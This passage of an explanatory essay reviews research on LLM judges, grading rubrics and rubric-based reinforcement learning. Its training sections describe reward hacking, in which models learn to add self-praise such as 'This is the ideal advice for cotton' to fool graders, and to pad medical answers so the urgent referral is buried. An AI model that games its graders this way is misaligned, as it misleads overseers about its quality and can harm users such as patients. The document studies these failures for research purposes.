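Both new versions produce perfect agreement among the judges. The editor has the judges' reasons but none of the experts' marks, so it has no way to determine which version is right. If it chooses correctly on some clauses and wrongly on others, the judges will agree more with each other, but their average agreement with the experts will hardly change. That would look like the SummEval result, although the study doesn't show that this happened.

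Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found something similar with a more detailed rubric. Four models had to decide whether a program could check a regulatory requirement or it needed judgement. Adding a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples made the models unanimous on 71 requirements they had disagreed about. They were right on 57.7% of these, compared with 88.8% of the requirements they had agreed on without the extra guidance.

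The 71 disputed requirements were presumably harder, so those two figures exaggerate the problem. A majority vote without the guidance was right on 49.3% of the 71, so the guidance helped. But labelling all 71 as checkable by a program would have been right 74.6% of the time. When Rhodes replaced the worked examples with equally valid ones, accuracy was 75.9% on the disputed requirements that became unanimous. The choice of examples therefore mattered a lot, though a language model had supplied most of the reference answers.

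A missing convention is even harder to find. In the physics paper from the previous section, all five judges might take a mark off every time Ana leaves out a unit. They would then agree completely on the clause about units, so the software would never select it and the human rule would stay missing. Adding more judges would help only if some of them applied the human rule.

Judges sometimes guess differently when a rule is missing, as they did with the dialogue replies that had no supplied fact. Comparing the judges on a panel would reveal those differences, but it can't reveal errors that the judges share.

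*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from Thai bar-exam essays. The marking regulation doesn't specify a band for answers that omit a particular citation. On three disputed marks for one question, one human examiner read the regulation strictly and two put the answers in an upper band, while three AI judges all chose a middle band. They had all noticed the missing citation. Anyone looking only at the AI judges would conclude that the regulation was clear, even though the examiners disagreed about what it meant.

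Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, comparing five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs.

| Criterion | Two humans | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
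| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. They seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human one, and averaging more AI judges would reproduce that standard more precisely. The gap between the AI judges and people was smaller for task quality, where raters could check whether an answer met explicit requirements.

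### RAND's test of simple and complex graders

Other automatic methods change more of the prompt. The research organisation RAND compared five ways of building an AI grader in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026):

- Single rubric: one prompt contains the instructions, the rubric and the answer.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a role for the grader.
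- List of items: the grader checks each item separately, and software adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition: a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and software adjusts their weights.
- Prompt optimisation: a tool called DSPy searches for the instructions and examples that give the smallest error on a set of practice answers.

Dev and colleagues tested these with five models on four benchmarks with expert marks. PERSUADE contains school essays, HarmBench contains chatbot replies to harmful requests, and BioTAQ contains written answers about biology techniques. TwistDNA contains records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of each scale.

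| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied for lowest in one. The list of items did better for three models on BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 things to check. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the list cut the error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Smaller models may do poorly at checking many things at once.

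RAND's headline figure is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Error fell by 9 points on TwistDNA, compared with GPT-4.1 nano, and by 21 to 25 points on HarmBench, compared with Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. But both baseline models also used the single-rubric prompt, so the reductions mostly show that stronger models grade better. The table above is a better guide to whether simple prompts beat complex ones.

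Prompt optimisation did not always fail. On HarmBench, it failed badly for GPT-4.1 but came within about 3 points of the single rubric for the other four models. On TwistDNA, four models had the same 18.8% error after optimisation, possibly because the new prompt led them to give the same marks.

Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimiser overfitted its synthetic practice answers. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer to earn a particular mark, and o4-mini marked it. The software kept only answers whose marks matched the intended ones, and an expert then checked those for errors. Such answers may differ from real ones. They also mostly reflect how the two models interpret the rubric, so if neither model applies a convention, an optimiser is unlikely to learn it from these answers.

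Another possible reason metaprompting failed is that it asked a model to make the rubric more detailed. On HarmBench, this raised the error of all five models to between 44% and 52%. Han and Kim also had their editor rewrite whole rubrics in one go, but told it not to add new criteria, and human agreement changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. A model can probably tidy up a rubric safely, but new rules need to come from outside the model.

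RAND tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and did not test any reasoning models. A current model might write better rubrics or cope better with complicated ones.

### What judges can find cheaply

Label-free methods are most useful for finding unclear wording. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for situations where models gave very different responses. In tests of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, high-disagreement situations had 5 to 13 times the rate of frequent violations. Examining these situations revealed rules that contradicted each other, and three models acting as judges interpreted some of the rules differently. A person reading a long document might miss such conflicts, and running several models costs little. Han and Kim spent about $237 on nearly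 130,000 judge requests.

Some faults also have only one sensible correction. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict. Making the pass condition clearer needs no expert judgement, because nobody doubts what the criterion means.

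Han and Kim found this fault by giving each judge invented answers that were obviously good or bad. This check takes little effort and can catch a mistake even when every judge makes it. Disagreement did not lead them to the fault, and the criterion was not among the five that the software selected.

It is also possible to remove an unclear item instead of rewriting it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each rubric item by how often all the judges agree on it:

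score = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + answers judged)

If the judges agree on nine of ten answers, the score is 10/12, or 0.83. If they agree on eight, it is 9/12, or 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.80, the software keeps an item with nine agreements and drops one with eight.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this raised the chance-corrected agreement between AI judges and humans from 0.604 to 0.743, a large gain for a method that chooses items without human labels. But part of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult judgements, since the filtered rubric covers less. An exam board couldn't drop "quality of argument" from an essay mark scheme just because AI judges disagree about it.

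The filter needs at least three judges, and it can't add a criterion missing from the rubric. It would also keep the clause about units if every judge deducted a mark each time, because unanimous verdicts score highest. On JudgmentBench, the AI judges gave positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for the human labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't fully remove this kind of mismatch.

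Some unclear words have no agreed meaning for a model to find. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* discusses OpenAI's proposed rubric for detecting political bias, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". People with different political views would define that term differently, so a panel of models might agree on a definition that many of those people reject.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then deciding what the clauses should mean from a few human labels or the original instructions to raters. For the summary with the date, an expert would only have to say whether exact dates are acceptable. Finding the problem with the missing units would still require a comparison with human marks, because the judges' verdicts don't reveal it.

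## Rubrics used as rewards when training language models

AI developers also use rubrics to train language models, and the scores affect what the model later writes. A program can check the answer to a sum but not the quality of medical advice, so for open-ended questions developers often have an AI grader score answers against a rubric. If the rubric omits a convention, training can teach the model to break that convention.

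### How a score changes the model

In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. A grader decides which criteria each answer meets, and software adds up the points to get the answer's reward. It then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

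Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the rubric gives 4 points for blotting the stain, 3 for using cold water and 3 for explaining why the method suits cotton. None of the model's four answers explains why the method suits cotton, but two say "This is the ideal advice for cotton", and the grader wrongly gives those two the last 3 points.

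| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with a 4-point penalty for self-praise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot, cold water | 7 | 0 | 7 | +1.26 |
| Blot, cold water, self-praise | 10 | +1.41 | 6 | +0.63 |
| Blot | 4 | −1.41 | 4 | −0.63 |
| Blot, self-praise | 7 | 0 | 3 | −1.26 |

A human marker would ignore self-praise, so few people would think to mention it in a rubric. Without a penalty, it adds 3 points to an answer's score and becomes more common with each round of training. A penalty of 2 points would still leave a gain of 1 point, and a penalty of 3 would only cancel the grader's mistake.

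In ordinary marking, a missing rule affects only the scripts where it matters, but in training it can make the fault it fails to penalise more common. A model that at first praises itself in 3% of its answers may end up doing so in most of them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models learned to fool the grader with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant".

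In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this behaviour by adding a bonus for self-praise to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on HealthBench's medical questions. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after normal training and 36.1 after training with the bonus. The experiment shows how much harm rewarding self-praise can do, but not how often ordinary graders reward it.

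In two of the eight combinations of dataset and bonus, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus. GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes sometimes, and in these two cases the model may have rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

### Comparing answers to find missing criteria

Rezaei and colleagues tried to add missing criteria during training. In their example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only rewards saying that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Both get full marks, but a reader comparing them side by side can see a difference that the rubric misses.

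Their method, OnlineRubrics, makes such comparisons before each training step:

1. The model in training, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, answers a question that already has a human-written rubric.
2. A control model answers the same question. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
3. An extractor model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers. It proposes criteria, with weights, for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
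4. The extractor's proposals go through a second prompt that merges duplicates, which typically leaves about eight.
5. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers against the human and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

The extractor is instructed to look for answers that game the rubric and to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers.

Rezaei and colleagues trained separate models on 1,500 general questions and 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. They compared their method with several simpler rewards. One was an overall rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and another was a rubric that o3-mini wrote in advance. Others used the human rubric alone, with a fixed set of general requirements, or with criteria that o3-mini proposed after seeing single answers. The AlpacaEval column shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to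 those of a reference model.

| Reward | General questions: rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | Expert questions: rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| Overall rating | 58.8 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Rubric by o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 37.1 |
| Human rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 39.2 |
| Human rubric and general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 39.7 |
| Human rubric and criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
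| OnlineRubrics, original model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 41.4 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous version as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 41.5 |

OnlineRubrics gained about 2 points over the human rubric alone on both rubric scores, and up to 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Much of the AlpacaEval gain may come from length, because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. On AlpacaEval's length-corrected measure, the win rate rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 or 31.5, depending on the control, and the untrained model already had 28.2. On the rubric scores, comparing pairs of answers was only slightly better than reading single answers, and the published figures have no margins of error.

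The rubric scores in the table use only human-written criteria, on questions the researchers kept out of training. OnlineRubrics' higher scores therefore don't come from marking it against criteria it added, and those added criteria evidently helped the model do more of what people had asked for.

This doesn't show that the extractor found the conventions the experts had left out. Scores from a human rubric that doesn't mention self-praise can't show whether the model has stopped praising itself. The new criteria may instead have given more frequent feedback on qualities the human rubrics already covered. GPT-4.1-mini also graded both the training answers and the final test, so a trick that earned undeserved marks from it in training could raise the test score too. That is less of a worry because a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also preferred the OnlineRubrics models more often than the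 model trained on the human rubric alone.

A language model sorted the new criteria into themes. Practicality and real-world feasibility accounted for 8.3%, resistance to gaming for 7.7% and clear organisation for 6.6%. Other themes included reproducibility, evidence and uncertainty. One criterion was that an answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which would discourage a model from listing everything that might earn a point. Rezaei and colleagues had instructed the extractor to look for anti-gaming criteria, which partly explains that theme.

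### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for answers that satisfy a rubric's wording but violate its meaning. The most carefully controlled evidence of this kind of exploitation comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions in three separate runs and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

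After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded the results. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, which more than offset the 0.9 points lost by deleting the most important recommendation. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about 1 point.

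This rubric lacked a rule for combining its criteria. A doctor would not let a reminder to drink water make up for a missed emergency, but adding up points allows it. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed how each one counted toward the score. In the grouped version below, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

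| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. Even the best version remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so extra material can still raise an answer's score.

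*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on criteria that are missing altogether. In the rubrics studied, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and only 8.6% was on criteria about errors or unwanted content. After medical training with a strong grader, AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

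A weak grader makes the problem worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected a growing share of newly earned medical credit, from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and used only AI judges.

Both explanations could be true, since a rubric can omit both a penalty and a rule for combining criteria. Neither fully explains the medical results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the conditions for failure were meant to supply missing penalties, but removing them lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points. The same kind of reward also worked well in creative writing, where judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. Clinicians did not judge the medical answers directly in either study, so the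 size of the harm to patients is uncertain.

### Rubrics that change during training

A criterion stops affecting training once every answer in a group meets it, because it adds the same number of points to each. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced only these criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts, eight for each request. When all eight scripts got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace it with one based on a way the scripts still differed.

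In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script presented its ghost as a fear of failure without explaining the supernatural events, and scored zero on it.

Across four runs, models trained with a fixed rubric for each request averaged 71.98 out of 100 on a separate set of 12 measures. Replacing these rubrics during training with ones that penalised observed flaws raised the average to 75.80, while ones that rewarded desirable qualities raised it to 73.96. But changing rubrics during training doesn't always help, since two earlier methods for doing so, which Tian and colleagues adapted to the same task, did worse than the matching fixed rubrics.

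This method also removes old criteria from the rubric, so they become unwritten again. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still largely met the earlier requirements, but the model might drift from them over a longer training run. OnlineRubrics avoids this risk by keeping the original criteria when it adds new ones.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics on current answers from the model being graded. This worked better than continuing to use the original model's answers, which could make the rubric writer worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Its Rubric Dropout method leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that were missing from the rubric.

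### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why reward functions go wrong by comparing them to employment contracts, which also have gaps, though employees don't usually exploit every one. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every situation. People can't write one because they can't foresee every situation, drafting it would cost too much, and courts can't verify everything that matters. For example, a contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not cover a hurricane destroying the crop.

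Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of reward functions face similar limits, so gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. In their example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. A person paid per box would walk around a vase in the way, but the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases.

The person treats the contract as containing an implied term about breakages. A court might make them pay for the vase, their employer might fire them, or they might feel guilty. Law and social norms therefore supply what the contract leaves out, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need a way to draw on similar outside resources. They don't propose programming in a fixed list of norms, because norms depend on context. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

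Economists have shown that when a job has several tasks, a weaker reward for the measurable task can be better. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may neglect goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Medical rubrics seem to create the same problem when they reward an answer for naming facts but not for making the urgent advice easy to find.

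*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract argument to language models, but they differ from the robot, which had no information that vases matter. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about manners, medicine and law, and can probably explain why an emergency referral should come first. Before the training in the medical experiment, the model scored 54.1 on appropriateness without a rubric. The training more than halved that score, so what the model had already learned did not preserve the convention.

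The contract worker knows the norm and has a reason to follow it. In GRPO, the reason has to come from the reward or another part of the training method. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which can preserve good behavior that the rubric doesn't cover. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

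The grader could also fill gaps in a rubric, as a court supplies implied terms in a contract. When the medical grader read the whole checklist and gave one overall score, appropriateness was 10.7 points higher than when software added up separate verdicts. The grader may have judged for itself which criteria mattered most, although the experiment doesn't establish this. OnlineRubrics is closer to renegotiating a contract after a gap appears. But the extractor's criteria take effect immediately, without needing anyone's approval, while people can challenge a court's reading of a contract.

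### Whose preferences do the new criteria reflect?

In one of the expert questions, a user has the chemical glyoxal in the lab and wants to make another compound from it. The human rubric gives 5 points for including glyoxal as the starting material. The extractor added a 4-point criterion that also accepts a different starting material if the answer justifies it with a significant cost or safety advantage.

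The expert's rule still applies, so an answer that uses glyoxal scores 5 points more than one that justifies an alternative. But if none of the answers in a group uses glyoxal, the expert's rule gives them all zero and has no effect on training. The extractor's criterion then rewards the answer that most convincingly justifies not using glyoxal.

The extractor, a language model, proposed 13 criteria for this question, worth 43 points in total. The positive criteria in the human rubric are worth 51, so the model's criteria made up nearly half of the available points. Some of them cover material the user didn't ask for, such as larger-scale production, which a chemist might consider either helpful or padding.

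Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. They compare the training step under the rubric with the step under the full list, and prove that:

difference between the steps ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

G measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, the limit is 5G, and adding the one with weight 3 lowers it to 2G. This reduction assumes that the new criterion belongs on the full list. If the extractor instead adds one with a weight of 4 that the experts would reject, the limit rises to 9G by the same reasoning.

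The extractor's criteria raised scores on human-written rubrics, which is some evidence that its preferences are not far from the experts'. But training on rubrics written entirely by o3-mini gave worse results on most measures than training on human rubrics, so the model is not a good substitute for the experts.

The video script study has a similar weakness, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacement criteria and scored the final scripts. Claude Sonnet 5 and a small group of people also preferred the new scripts. In 60 blind comparisons, a majority of the human raters chose the new method's script 38 times and the fixed rubric's 13 times, and nine comparisons had no winner. But the raters were computer science PhD students, whose tastes may differ from scriptwriters'. *EvoRubrics* (2026) goes further and trains the rubric writer and the answering model together, "even without external supervision".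 Agreement between those two models would not show that either had learned an expert's standard, for the same reason that consensus among AI judges doesn't.

Experts can't check every proposed criterion, because one pass through the training data produces about eight new ones for each of 1,864 expert questions, or roughly 15,000 in total. Experts could review the types that recur most often, as they might review rules from an interview, and developers could limit the weight of criteria that nobody has approved.

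A more direct test would be to hide a few criteria from each expert rubric before training and count how many of them the extractor proposes. Experts could then sort its other proposals into useful additions, padding and mistakes.
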